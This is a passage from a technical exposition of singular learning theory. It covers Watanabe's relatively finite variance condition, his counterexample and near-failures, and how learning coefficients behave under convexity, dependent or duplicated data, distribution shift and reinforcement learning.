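After resolution of singularities, the excess loss is $K(g(u)) = u^{2k}$, and the proof requires dividing $f$ by $u^k$. We can expand $f(x, g(u))$ in powers of one coordinate, $u_1$, with coefficients that depend on $x$ and the other coordinates. If the first nonzero term had a power $r$ smaller than $k_1$, then $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ would shrink like $u_1^{2r}$ while $K$ shrank like $u_1^{2k_1}$. The ratio $\mathbb{E}[f^2]/K$ would then grow without limit as $u_1$ went to zero, which would violate the condition. So every term below the power $k_1$ vanishes for almost every $x$, and $u_1^{k_1}$ divides $f$. Repeating the argument for the other coordinates gives $f = u^k a(x, u)$.

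Watanabe introduced the condition in 2010 in a slightly different form. He called a problem renormalizable if, near the optimal set,

$$L(w) - L(w_0) \ge A\,D(p_0\,\|\,p_w)$$

for some $A > 0$, where $p_0$ is the best distribution in the model, $p_w$ is the one with parameter $w$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. So if the model moves a certain distance from its best distribution, the loss must rise by at least a fixed fraction of that distance. The name comes from physics, where a family of functions is sometimes called renormalizable if some rescaling brings it to a common limit. Here the rescaling is the substitution $t = nu^{2k}$ from the last step of the free energy proof.

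To connect the two forms, he used the fact that both densities integrate to one, which gives

$$D(p_0\,\|\,p_w) = \int p_0(x)\left(f + e^{-f} - 1\right)dx.$$

The bracket is close to $f^2/2$ when $f$ is small, so the divergence is roughly half the second moment of $f$. This derivation averages $f^2$ under $p_0$, while Watanabe's later papers average it under $q$. The two averages agree up to constant factors if $q/p_0$ stays between two positive constants.

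### Where the condition holds

If $q$ is realizable, then $q = p_0$ and the excess loss equals the divergence in the renormalizable condition, so the condition holds with $A = 1$. The second moment of $f$ is then close to $2K$. For the model $N(a, 1)$ with data from $N(0, 1)$, the mean of $f$ is $a^2/2$ and its second moment is $a^2 + a^4/4$, which is $2 + a^2/2$ times the mean.

In this example, the ratio stays near 2 close to the optimum but has no upper bound as $a$ grows. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) gives the same family, with an unrestricted mean, as an example where a global version of the condition fails. Watanabe's theorems assume a compact parameter set, which avoids this difficulty.

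If $q$ is regular for the model, $K$ grows at least like the squared distance from $w_0$, and the second moment of $f$ grows at most like it. The ratio of the second moment to $K$ therefore stays bounded even when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of $N(\mu, 1)$ fitted to data with variance $\sigma^2$, this ratio approaches $2\sigma^2$, so misfit changes the constant $C$ but not the rate of learning.

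Redundant weights alone do not make the condition fail. Both sides of the inequality depend on $w$ only through $p(x|w)$, so the condition depends on the set of distributions near the optimum, not on how the weights parameterize it. For example, the network with output $w_1w_2x$ and Gaussian noise is singular, but its outputs are the straight lines through the origin, which form a regular family with one slope parameter. The condition therefore holds even when the true function is curved, as long as the moments are finite. Rescaling symmetries in a ReLU network cannot make the condition fail either.

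In the remaining case, the data distribution lies outside the model and is singular for it in a way that reparametrization cannot remove. Watanabe notes that the condition sometimes fails in this case.

### Watanabe's counterexample

The 2010 paper on learning curves gives a model with one parameter for which the condition fails at a unique optimum. The data are points $(x, y)$ in the plane from the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$. The model is a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean

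$$\left(a,\ \sqrt{a^4 - a^2 + 1}\right).$$

The squared distance of this mean from the origin is $a^2 + (a^4 - a^2 + 1) = 1 + a^4$. The divergence from the truth is half of that, so it is smallest at $a = 0$, where the mean is $(0, 1)$. The excess loss is therefore $K = a^4/2$, and by the volume law, $\lambda = 1/4$ and $m = 1$.

Writing $h(a) = \sqrt{a^4 - a^2 + 1} - 1$, which is close to $-a^2/2$ for small $a$, the log density ratio is

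$$f = -ax - h(a)\,y + \frac{a^4}{2}.$$

The second moment of $f$ is $a^2 + h(a)^2 + a^8/4$, which is approximately $a^2$ near the optimum $a = 0$. The ratio of the second moment to the mean is therefore about $2/a^2$, which diverges as $a \to 0$. Since $u^k$ is $a^2$ up to a constant, dividing the term $-ax$ in $f$ by $u^k$ leaves $-x/a$ up to a constant, which also diverges for nonzero $x$. The variance of $f$ shrinks like the square root of $K$, which is the case $\theta = 1/2$.

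This happens because the model's curve of possible means almost follows a contour of constant population loss near $(0, 1)$. These contours are circles around the truth, which is at the origin, and the curve lies outside the unit circle by only about $a^4/2$. Moving the mean sideways by 0.1 therefore raises the loss by only 0.00005.

Fitting the model means finding the point on the curve nearest to the sample mean of the data. When the points of an arc are almost equally far from the origin, a small displacement of the sample mean moves the nearest point a long way. Write $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ for $\sqrt{n}$ times the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the sample mean, which makes them independent standard Gaussian variables. The total empirical excess loss is then

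$$nK_n(a) = n\,\frac{a^4}{2} - \sqrt{n}\,\big[\xi_1 a + \xi_2 h(a)\big].$$

The term with $\xi_2$ is of lower order. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

$$a_*^3 = \frac{\xi_1}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

With a million examples, the sample mean is typically off by 0.001 horizontally, which shifts the fitted $a$ by about 0.08. In a regular model with the same noise, the shift would be about 0.001.

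The posterior has a width of order $n^{-1/3}$ around $a_*$, which is itself of order $n^{-1/6}$. For large $n$, a parameter drawn from the posterior therefore has an expected excess loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a_*^4}{2}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 2^{-4/3}\,\mathbb{E}|\xi_1|^{4/3}\,n^{-2/3} \approx 0.165\,n^{-2/3}.$$

The constant in Watanabe's paper gives 0.415 instead, because it omits the factor $2^{-4/3}$ that comes from the 2 in the equation for $a_*$. This omission does not affect the exponent.

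At the fitted point, $nK_n$ equals $-\frac{3}{2}na_*^4$, whose mean is about $-0.495\,n^{1/3}$. Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian around $a_*$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] = nL(w_0) - 0.495\,n^{1/3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log n + O(1).$$

The failure adds a new leading term and changes the coefficient of the logarithm from $1/4$ to $1/3$. With a million examples, the new term is about $-50$, while $\lambda \log n$ is 3.5. The table compares the example with what Watanabe's formulas would give for $\lambda = 1/4$ at $\beta = 1$.

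| Expected value | Under the condition | In the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy minus $nL(w_0)$ | $\frac{1}{4}\log n$ | $-0.495\,n^{1/3}$ |
| Excess loss of one posterior draw | $(\frac{1}{4} + \nu)/n$ | $0.165\,n^{-2/3}$ |
| Excess loss of the Bayesian prediction | $1/(4n)$ | $-0.165\,n^{-2/3}$ |
| Functional variance | constant, $2\nu$ | $0.66\,n^{1/3}$ |

The Bayesian prediction has a negative excess loss, so it is better than any single parameter. The posterior spreads along an arc that curves around the truth, so averaging over it gives a point inside the arc, closer to the truth. A practitioner who keeps one set of weights gets the positive error in the second row.

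The LLC estimator also goes wrong. It samples around the fitted $a_*$, where the loss is approximately quadratic for large $n$, so the estimate tends to $1/2$, twice the true $\lambda$. WAIC, which estimates the generalization loss from the training data, still works. Watanabe showed that its expected value matches the expected loss of the Bayesian prediction up to an error smaller than $n^{-2/3}$, even though the functional variance no longer converges. He suggested that a more general law might cover both kinds of problem, but wrote that the general case without the condition was still difficult to analyze.

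### Near-failures

The counterexample depends on a coincidence. Suppose that a smooth curve of Gaussian means has curvature $\kappa$ at its best point and bends toward a truth at distance $R$. For a small step $s$ along the curve, the excess loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \kappa R)s^2$. This quadratic term vanishes only if $\kappa R = 1$, when the truth lies exactly at the center of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. The minimum is regular if the truth is slightly closer, and the point is no longer a minimum if the truth is slightly farther away.

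Close approaches to this coincidence don't need such exact tuning. Adding $\delta a^2$ under the square root in Watanabe's model, with a small positive $\delta$, changes the excess loss to

$$K = \frac{\delta a^2}{2} + \frac{a^4}{2}.$$

The optimum is now regular, so every hypothesis of the theorems holds and $\lambda = 1/2$, but the constant $C$ is about $2/\delta$. If the quadratic term dominates, the fitted parameter is $a \approx \xi_1/(\delta\sqrt{n})$. The quadratic term dominates when $a^2$ is well below $\delta$, which requires $n$ to be well above $\delta^{-3}$. Until then, the quartic term dominates and the error of a single draw falls as $n^{-2/3}$. The threshold is around a thousand examples for $\delta = 0.1$ and around a million for $\delta = 0.01$.

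Even above the threshold, the learning coefficient describes only part of the error. In this example $I = 1$ and $J = \delta$, so the singular fluctuation is $\nu = 1/(2\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the excess loss of a posterior draw is $(\lambda + \nu)/n = 50.5/n$, of which $\lambda$ contributes $0.5/n$. Yano, Maeda and Yamamoto (2024) extend Watanabe's theory to quantum states in *Statistical inference for quantum singular models*, and write that the geometrical meaning of $\nu$ is still unknown. In this regular example, however, $\nu$ does have a geometrical meaning, since it is large when the model's curve is close to a contour of constant loss.

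The matrices $I$ and $J$ also give a test for models with many parameters. At an interior minimum, the condition fails if some direction $v$ has $v^\top J v = 0$ but $v^\top I v > 0$. The loss is flat to second order along such a direction, while the log likelihoods of individual examples change to first order. When $q$ is realizable, $I = J$ and no such direction exists. Otherwise, a large ratio of $v^\top I v$ to $v^\top J v$ indicates that the condition nearly fails.

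Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the matrix of second derivatives near a trained network's weights generally has a rank far below the number of weights. This low rank alone does not determine whether the relatively finite variance condition holds. If a flat direction reflects redundant weights, the individual log likelihoods are also constant along it, so it does not cause the condition to fail.

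### The Bernstein condition and convexity

Learning theorists call the same inequality the Bernstein condition. For a general loss function, it bounds the second moment of the excess loss on one example by a constant times the mean of that excess loss. When the loss is negative log likelihood, the excess loss on one example is $f$, and the condition is Watanabe's inequality. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) attributes the name to Bartlett and Mendelson, who showed in 2006 that the condition is sufficient for fast rates with bounded losses, even if the best possible predictor lies outside the model.

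These results don't assume a Bayesian learner. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) compares signal with noise for a learner that minimizes the training loss. Without the condition, a crude bound on the excess loss is of order $n^{-1/2}$, and with the condition the bound improves to order $1/n$. The guide adds that nonparametric classes generally can't achieve $1/n$, because controlling the noise over so many functions at once slows the rate. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes the same improvement for bounds on learners that draw their parameters at random.

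Convexity is the usual way to guarantee the condition. Let $R(g)$ be the expected loss of a prediction function $g$, and let $g_*$ be the best function in the class. If the loss is strongly convex in the prediction with constant $\eta$, then averaging two predictions gains at least an amount proportional to their squared difference:

$$R\left(\frac{g + g_*}{2}\right) \le \frac{R(g) + R(g_*)}{2} - \frac{\eta}{8}\,\mathbb{E}|g - g_*|^2.$$

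If the class contains the average, the left side is at least $R(g_*)$, and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}|g - g_*|^2 \le \frac{4}{\eta}\left[R(g) - R(g_*)\right].$$

*Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016) derives this constant, which implies that predictions cannot change much without a proportionate rise in the loss. If the loss also changes at a bounded rate with the prediction, the second moment of the excess loss satisfies a bound of the same form.

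Network classes are generally not convex, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually not the output of any network of the same size. In Nagayasu and Watanabe's example of one sigmoid fitted to a plateau, the two mirrored solutions have equal loss. Their average fits better than either but needs two hidden units. In a convex class with a strongly convex loss, two different functions could not both minimize the loss. A network with $2h$ hidden units can represent the average of two networks with $h$ hidden units each, but the wider class is still not convex, because it can't represent every average of its own members.

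The condition can hold or fail for linear networks. If no layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can express every linear map, and the set of all linear maps is convex. With squared loss, the condition then holds for any data distribution with suitable moments, however redundant the weights are.

A bottleneck changes this. Suppose that the inputs are two-dimensional with distribution $N(0, I)$, the true map is a diagonal matrix with entries $s_1 > s_2 > 0$, the noise has unit variance, and a single hidden unit restricts the network to matrices of rank one. The best such matrix keeps $s_1$ and drops $s_2$. Rotating its input and output directions together by a small angle $\phi$, and refitting its scale, gives

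$$K \approx s_1(s_1 - s_2)\,\phi^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] \approx s_1^2(2 + s_2^2)\,\phi^2.$$

For $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0.99$, the mean square of the log-loss difference between the two solutions is about 300 times its mean. At $s_1 = s_2$ there is a continuous family of tied optima, and the condition fails. So a network can come close to violating the condition whenever two features of the data are almost equally useful and it has capacity for only one.

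The condition can also hold without convexity. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) points out that for squared loss it holds in a nonconvex class if the targets equal some function in the class plus independent noise with mean zero, which is the realizable case again. The PAC-Bayes introduction adds bounded losses whose minimum expected value is zero, as in classification without label noise. If a loss lies between 0 and $B$, its square is at most $B$ times itself, so the inequality follows. Classifiers with clean labels may come close to this case, though their log loss has no upper bound and finite weights never bring it to zero. Language models are far from it, because the next word is often uncertain even for an ideal predictor.

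Learning theory has a weaker version of the condition that allows tied optima. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) uses a form due to Koltchinskii and still gets an excess loss of order $1/n$. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{n}$ term in the free energy, because the two optima in the sigmoid example perform equally well on new data, and the learner's error near each one is of the usual order. A finite set of ties therefore changes the free energy without slowing the learning of a single trained network. In the counterexample with one optimum, the free energy changes and the single network also learns more slowly.

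### Why a local minimum needs its own condition

Training may end at a local minimum $w^*$ whose population loss is above the global minimum. Within a small ball around it, $w^*$ is the best parameter, but its distribution is not $q$, even if some distant parameter reproduces $q$ exactly. The problem restricted to the ball is therefore unrealizable, so realizability no longer guarantees relatively finite variance. Lau and colleagues assume the condition separately for the ball when they derive the local free energy formula.

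This assumption can fail even in a realizable problem, as we can see by multiplying both coordinates of the mean in Watanabe's counterexample by $1 - a^6$. The mean is then the origin at $a = \pm 1$, so the model contains the true distribution. Both points are nondegenerate minima, and the global theorems hold with $\lambda = 1/2$. Near $a = 0$, however, the excess loss relative to $a = 0$ is still $a^4/2$ to leading order, and the second moment of $f$ is still about $a^2$. So $a = 0$ is a local minimum with an LLC of $1/4$, but its local free energy contains the same $n^{1/3}$ term as before.

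The volume law does not need the variance condition, so an LLC still exists at a point where the condition does not hold. But the link between this volume exponent and the free energy of the neighborhood fails there, and researchers rely on that link when they use LLCs to predict which of two regions has more posterior mass.

### Has anyone checked it for a real network?

No published work appears to have verified the condition, or measured its constant, for a network trained on real data. Lau and colleagues call it conceptually more significant than the other technical assumptions. They note that it holds automatically when a target network generates the labels, as in their experiments with deep linear networks and some with nonlinear networks. They write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for their experiments with real data.

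Other papers state the condition without testing it, or avoid the need for it. *From Global to Local* lists it among the requirements for the theorem behind its LLC estimates. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, avoid the need for it by assuming realizability throughout. In his 2024 review, Watanabe still includes the condition among the hypotheses of the main results and warns that the free energy behaves differently without it.

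A direct test would take many weight settings near the trained ones and subtract the trained network's loss from each setting's loss on every held-out example. On logarithmic axes, a plot of each setting's second moment of these differences against their mean should have a slope of 1 if the condition holds, and a slope of $1/2$ in a case like the counterexample. With $N$ held-out examples, the standard error of the mean difference is $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f^2]/N}$, so detecting an excess loss of 0.001 when $C = 200$ takes well over 200,000 examples. Some of the mean differences can also be negative, because the trained weights are not exactly at a population minimum.

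The functional variance is easier to check, because it requires only training data and posterior samples. If it settles to a constant as the dataset grows, that is consistent with the condition. Steady growth like $n^{1/3}$ would be evidence against it. Neither test could prove the condition, because it concerns the limit as the excess loss goes to zero. But the near-failures suggest that the size of $C$ matters more in practice than whether it is finite, and we could estimate that size from measurements at realistic losses.

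## What if the training data are not independent draws from one distribution?

Relatively finite variance limits how much the loss on one example can fluctuate. The theorems also depend on how these fluctuations add up over $n$ examples, which Watanabe assumes are drawn independently from a single distribution $q$. Training data depart from this assumption in four ways. Tokens in the same document depend on one another. A dataset can contain near-copies, and training can pass over it several times. The data mix can change during training, as when engineers fine-tune a language model on new text. In reinforcement learning, the learner's behavior determines which data it receives.

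### Which steps use independence

The free energy proof uses independence twice. Far from the optimum, it uses the law of large numbers to keep $L_n$ close to $L$, and near the optimum, it uses the central limit theorem to keep the noise term $\xi_n(u)$ at order one. The other steps don't need independence, because resolution of singularities uses only $L$ and division by $u^k$ uses only the distribution of a single example.

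For the free energy, something weaker than the central limit theorem is enough. Since $|\sqrt{n}\,u^k\xi_n| \le \frac{1}{2}nu^{2k} + \frac{1}{2}\xi_n^2$, the exponent in the Laplace-type integral lies between

$$-\tfrac{3}{2}\,nu^{2k} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi_n(u)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac{1}{2}\,nu^{2k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi_n(u)^2.$$

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses this inequality to compare a noisy posterior with a noise-free one. Replacing $n$ by $n/2$ or $3n/2$ changes $\lambda\log n$ only by a constant. So if the largest value of $|\xi_n|$ stays bounded in probability, the free energy formula holds with the same $\lambda$ and $m$, even if the data are not independent.

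The prediction theorem needs more, because it also assumes that the fresh example is independent of the training set.

### A correlated series

A first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), shows the difference. Each observation depends on the one before it:

$$X_t - \mu_0 = \rho\,(X_{t-1} - \mu_0) + e_t,$$

where the $e_t$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance $1 - \rho^2$. Each $X_t$ on its own has distribution $N(\mu_0, 1)$, and observations $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. For large $n$, the variance of their average is

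$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) \approx \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \cdots\right) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose a learner fits $N(\mu, 1)$ as if the observations were independent. The population loss depends only on the distribution of a single observation, so the excess loss is $(\mu - \mu_0)^2/2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$ for every $\rho$. But at $\rho = 0.9$ the variance of the sample average is 19 times what it would be for independent data. The posterior is just as narrow as it would be for independent data, but its center is typically more than four times as far from $\mu_0$.

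With a flat prior, the free energy contains the random term $-n(\bar X - \mu_0)^2/2$. Its mean changes from $-0.5$ to $-9.5$ but does not grow with $n$, so the coefficient of $\log n$ stays at $1/2$. The effect on prediction depends on where the test example comes from. The table gives the leading terms for the Bayesian prediction $N(\bar X, 1 + 1/n)$.

| Quantity | Independent data | AR(1) with $\rho = 0.9$ |
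|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean of the random term in the free energy | −0.5 | −9.5 |
| Excess loss on an unrelated observation | $0.5/n$ | $9.5/n$ |
| Excess loss on the next observation in the series | $0.5/n$ | $0.5/n$ |

The next observation tends to lie on the same side of $\mu_0$ as $\bar X$, and this correlation cancels the extra variance to leading order. The expected loss on the next observation, which equals $\mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n]$, is therefore still $\lambda/n$. For new data independent of the training data, $\lambda/n$ underestimates the expected loss by a factor of 19.

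Many processes behave like this one. Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*, study mixing processes, in which events far apart in time become nearly independent. They find that learners that minimize the training loss converge at the same rates as with independent data, with $n$ replaced by an effective number of observations. A million observations of the AR(1) series estimate its mean about as precisely as 53,000 independent ones would. Their results are not about singular models, and they require a loss whose values can be clipped without harm, which excludes the logistic loss used in many classifiers.

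Correlations that decay very slowly would change the free energy itself. If the correlation at distance $k$ falls like $k^{-s}$ with $s$ between 0 and 1, the variance of an average shrinks like $n^{-s}$ instead of $1/n$. Comparing signal with noise, as in the previous section, then gives a free energy term of order $n^{1-s}$, which grows faster than $\lambda\log n$.

### Tokens, documents and the choice of $n$

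The usual way to deal with dependence between tokens is to treat a whole sequence as one example. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) does this with contexts, which are strings of tokens of fixed length, and assumes they are drawn independently from a large corpus. The loss of a context is the sum over positions of the negative log probability of the next token. By the chain rule, this sum is the negative log probability of the whole context, apart from a term for the first token that doesn't depend on the weights. Tokens within a context can therefore depend on one another to any degree, because the independence assumption applies only between contexts.

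Treating each sequence as one draw makes $n$ the number of sequences instead of tokens. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) reports about 156 billion tokens in 365 million documents in C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, which is an average of about 427 tokens per document. $\log n$ is 25.8 if $n$ counts tokens and 19.7 if it counts documents.

The choice of $n$ does not change the total loss $nL_n$. It does not change $\lambda$ either, because multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the volume exponent unchanged. The two values of $\lambda\log n$ differ by $6.1\lambda$, which the formula's bounded remainder absorbs. But at the size of C4 this difference is 31 percent of the smaller value, so the leading terms alone do not give the free energy accurately.

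For the LLC estimator, $n$ and the loss must use the same unit. If $n$ counts documents but $L_n$ is an average per token, the sampler gives the data about 427 times too little weight. This would not change the estimate if the volume followed an exact power law, because the mean rise in loss would grow by the same factor. But in a real network the sampler would explore a much larger region, where the exponent may be different. Chen and Murfet note that practitioners often don't use $\beta = 1/\log n$ anyway, because the sampler behaves better at other temperatures.

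Documents are not fully independent either. Pages from one website share authors and templates, and contexts cut from the same long document are dependent.

Dependence between tokens is less of a problem when the model is correctly specified. If the weights $w_0$ reproduce the true distribution of each token given everything before it, then the gradient of that token's log probability has mean zero given the preceding text. Gradients at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. This doesn't hold for a misspecified model. If a network cannot represent an author's style, for example, its gradients can point in the same direction throughout a document. This raises the matrix $I$ for whole documents and the singular fluctuation $\nu$, but doesn't change the learning coefficient.

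### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from a hidden state that moves at random among a few values, each with its own output distribution. These models are singular. In *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models* (2003), Yamazaki and Watanabe used Watanabe's algebraic method to derive the asymptotic order of their free energy, or stochastic complexity. They followed it with a journal paper, *Algebraic geometry and stochastic complexity of hidden Markov models* (2005). *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) cites the journal paper when listing models whose learning coefficients researchers have bounded or computed exactly. *Stochastic complexity of variational Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2005) studies a variational approximation to Bayesian learning and finds that under some priors the stochastic complexity is much smaller than in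 identifiable models. It assumes that the model contains the true distribution.

A two-parameter example shows where the singularity comes from. A sequence of length $T$ starts in state 1, which emits $N(0,1)$. At each step the hidden state moves to state 2 with probability $a$ and then stays there, and state 2 emits $N(b,1)$. If the data are pure $N(0,1)$ noise, the model is correct whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. Near the crossing of these two lines, the excess loss per sequence is

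$$K \approx \frac{a^2b^2}{2}\left(1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + (T-1)^2\right).$$

This is the $w_1^2w_2^2$ singularity again, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, compared with $\lambda = d/2 = 1$ for a regular model. Longer sequences increase the constant but not the exponent.

This calculation keeps $T$ fixed and lets the number of independent sequences grow, which gives a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\log n - \log\log n$. If a single sequence grows in length instead, then with a flat prior, most of the near-optimal volume lies where $b$ is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $a$ can take any value. The penalty is then $\frac{1}{2}\log T$, without the second logarithm. So the two limits can give the same $\lambda$ but different $m$. Gerencsér and Molnár-Sáska's *Adaptive Encoding and Prediction of Hidden Markov Processes* studies how well adaptive procedures encode and predict such processes as observations accumulate.

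### Copies and repeated passes

Suppose that a dataset contains $c$ exact copies of each of $n'$ distinct examples. The average loss is the same as without the copies, but a learner that counts $n = cn'$ examples gives it $c$ times the weight. The result is exactly a Gibbs posterior on the distinct examples with inverse temperature $\beta = c$. The free energy still contains $\lambda\log n'$, and by Watanabe's formula for other temperatures the excess loss of the averaged prediction is approximately

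$$\frac{1}{n'}\left(\frac{\lambda - \nu}{c} + \nu\right).$$

In the earlier example of $N(\mu, 1)$ fitted to data with variance 4, $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\nu = 2$. With 100 distinct examples, the excess loss is 0.005, and including each example four times raises it to about 0.016. If $\lambda = \nu$, as in a realizable regular model, copies don't change the excess loss.

Near-copies have a similar effect on sampling noise. If the examples come in groups of $c$ and losses within a group have correlation $r$, the variance of the average loss grows by a factor of $1 + (c-1)r$. For groups of ten with correlation 0.9, this factor is 9.1.

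Some passages appear many times on the web because people quote them, and their frequency is part of $q$. If engineers remove the duplicates, they change the distribution and possibly its learning coefficient.

Training for more epochs, or passes over the same data, adds no examples. After ten epochs $L_n$ is still the same function, so $n$ should count only the distinct examples. Counting every example processed would multiply $n$ by ten, which amounts to choosing $\beta = 10$. The two counts agree when training makes a single pass.

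### When the distribution changes during training

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, so if the distribution changes during training, we must specify which distribution a value of $\lambda$ refers to for it to have a definite meaning.

Consider a network with one weight and output $w^2x$, plus Gaussian noise of variance one, where $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1$. The true slope is 0 in the first phase of training and 1 in the second. The excess losses in the two phases are

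$$K_1(w) = \frac{w^4}{2}, \qquad K_2(w) = \frac{(w^2-1)^2}{2}.$$

In the first phase the optimum is $w = 0$, with $\lambda = 1/4$. In the second phase the optima are $w = \pm 1$, with $\lambda = 1/2$. For the second phase's data, $w = 0$ is a local maximum of the loss, so it has no LLC.

A Bayesian learner that keeps all the data multiplies the likelihoods of the examples, so their order does not affect the result. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples comes from the second phase, the pooled loss is smallest at $w^2 = \alpha$, which is optimal for neither phase. With a million examples from the first phase and 10,000 from the second, $w$ is about $\pm 0.1$. Order matters for SGD because its gradients in the second phase come only from the new data, and with enough steps it ends near $w = \pm 1$. So even in this simple model, the posterior on all the data describes a fine-tuned network poorly.

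The choice of mix matters less when the sources do not conflict, meaning that one setting $w_0$ minimizes the loss on every source. The excess loss of a mixture is a weighted sum of the sources' excess losses, none of which is negative. Changing the weights while keeping them all positive changes this sum by at most a constant factor near $w_0$, so $\lambda$ stays the same. Removing a source can lower $\lambda$ but cannot raise it, because removal can only enlarge the set of nearly optimal parameters.

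A sequence is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a randomly chosen distribution. Suppose that, in the example, a single coin toss sets the slope to 0 or 1 before any data arrive. The data points are then dependent, because each gives information about the slope, and this dependence doesn't weaken with distance in the sequence. But they are independent given the slope, so Watanabe's theorems hold with $\lambda = 1/4$ or $1/2$, depending on the toss. If the coin were tossed again for every data point, the data would be independent, with an average slope of 1/2 and $\lambda = 1/2$. Data from the two-phase schedule are not exchangeable, because their order matters.

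Even when the distribution is fixed, LLC estimates may reflect only a coarser version of it. Chen and Murfet decompose the probabilities of token sequences into modes, which are patterns ordered by strength, much as a singular value decomposition orders the components of a matrix. They prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a threshold, under assumptions about how little a model's gradients respond to weak modes. The estimates then describe an effective distribution that leaves out the modes below the threshold.

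A rough calculation shows why rare patterns have little effect on estimates of the learning coefficient. With $n = 10^6$ contexts and $\beta = 1/\log n$, the factor $n\beta$ is about 72,000. If a pattern occurs in one context in a million, a change of weights that raises the loss on it by 1 changes the exponent of the Gibbs posterior by only 0.07. So two corpora that differ only in such patterns would give nearly the same estimates, even if their true learning coefficients differ.

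### Data that the learner produces

In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action after each observation. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states, observations and actions. As the agent learns, its policy changes, and so does the distribution of its trajectories.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extends the free energy formula to this setting. The regret $G(w)$, the shortfall of a policy's expected return from the best possible, replaces the population loss. The dataset consists of trajectories $\tau_i$, each generated by a policy with parameter $w_i$, usually an earlier version of the agent. Averaging their regrets directly would measure those old policies instead of the policy $w$, so they reweight each trajectory:

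$$G_n(w) = \frac{r_1\,g(\tau_1) + \cdots + r_n\,g(\tau_n)}{n}, \qquad r_i = q_w(\tau_i)\,/\,q_{w_i}(\tau_i).$$

Here $q_w(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under policy $w$, and $g(\tau)$ is the best expected return from its starting state minus the return it actually earned. The environment's own probabilities cancel in the ratio, which leaves only the probabilities of the actions. Every term has mean $G(w)$, although the terms have different distributions. Lyapunov's central limit theorem, which allows this, replaces the usual one. The posterior, proportional to $\varphi(w)\exp(-n\beta G_n(w))$, then satisfies

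$$F_n(U) = nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n + o_p(\log n)$$

at $\beta = 1$ in a small neighborhood $U$ of a local minimum $w_0$.

The theorem requires a compact parameter set, analytic policies, episodes of limited length and a model that contains an optimal policy. It also requires $g(\tau) \ge 0$ for every trajectory that can occur. This holds in a deterministic environment but can fail in a stochastic one. If the best action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, its expected return is 1, and a trajectory with reward 2 has $g = -1$. According to the paper, Edmund Lau found an error in the original formulation of this assumption.

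The variance condition compares the reweighted regret at $w$ with that at $w_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_{w'}}\left[\left(\frac{\big(q_w(\tau) - q_{w_0}(\tau)\big)\,g(\tau)}{q_{w'}(\tau)}\right)^2\right] \le C\,\big(G(w) - G(w_0)\big),$$

for all $w$ near $w_0$ and all policies $w'$ that produced data. At a global minimum it follows from $g \ge 0$, provided that $g$ and the probability ratios are bounded, by the same argument as for bounded losses with a minimum of zero. At a local minimum with positive regret it can fail, and someone has to check it case by case. This matters because the theory treats the plateaus in the middle of training as minima of this kind.

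The theorem only partly accounts for the learner's effect on its data. It takes $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ as given and treats the trajectories as independent. In actual training, earlier trajectories affect later ones through the weight updates. Each reweighted term still has mean $G(w)$ given everything before it, so a central limit theorem for martingales, which allows this kind of dependence, might suffice. The proof also assumes that the $w_i$ converge to a policy that is not optimal, which fits poorly with successful training.

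Elliott and colleagues then trained a convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise in a random cell. Most agents went through three phases. In the first, they moved up or left with equal probability. In the second, they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. In the third, they went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the mean LLC estimates in these phases were 28.4, 126.2 and 328.7, with standard deviations of 5.7, 47.0 and 85.2.

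The ordering is clear, but the estimates are hard to interpret as volume exponents. The estimator used $n\beta = 1000$, so a value of 328.7 means the sampled policies' mean regret was about 0.33 above the trained agent's. Regret cannot exceed 1 in this environment, so the samples were far from the limit of small excess loss that defines $\lambda$. The experiment also does not test the new formula directly, because it estimated LLCs along training runs but did not measure free energies.

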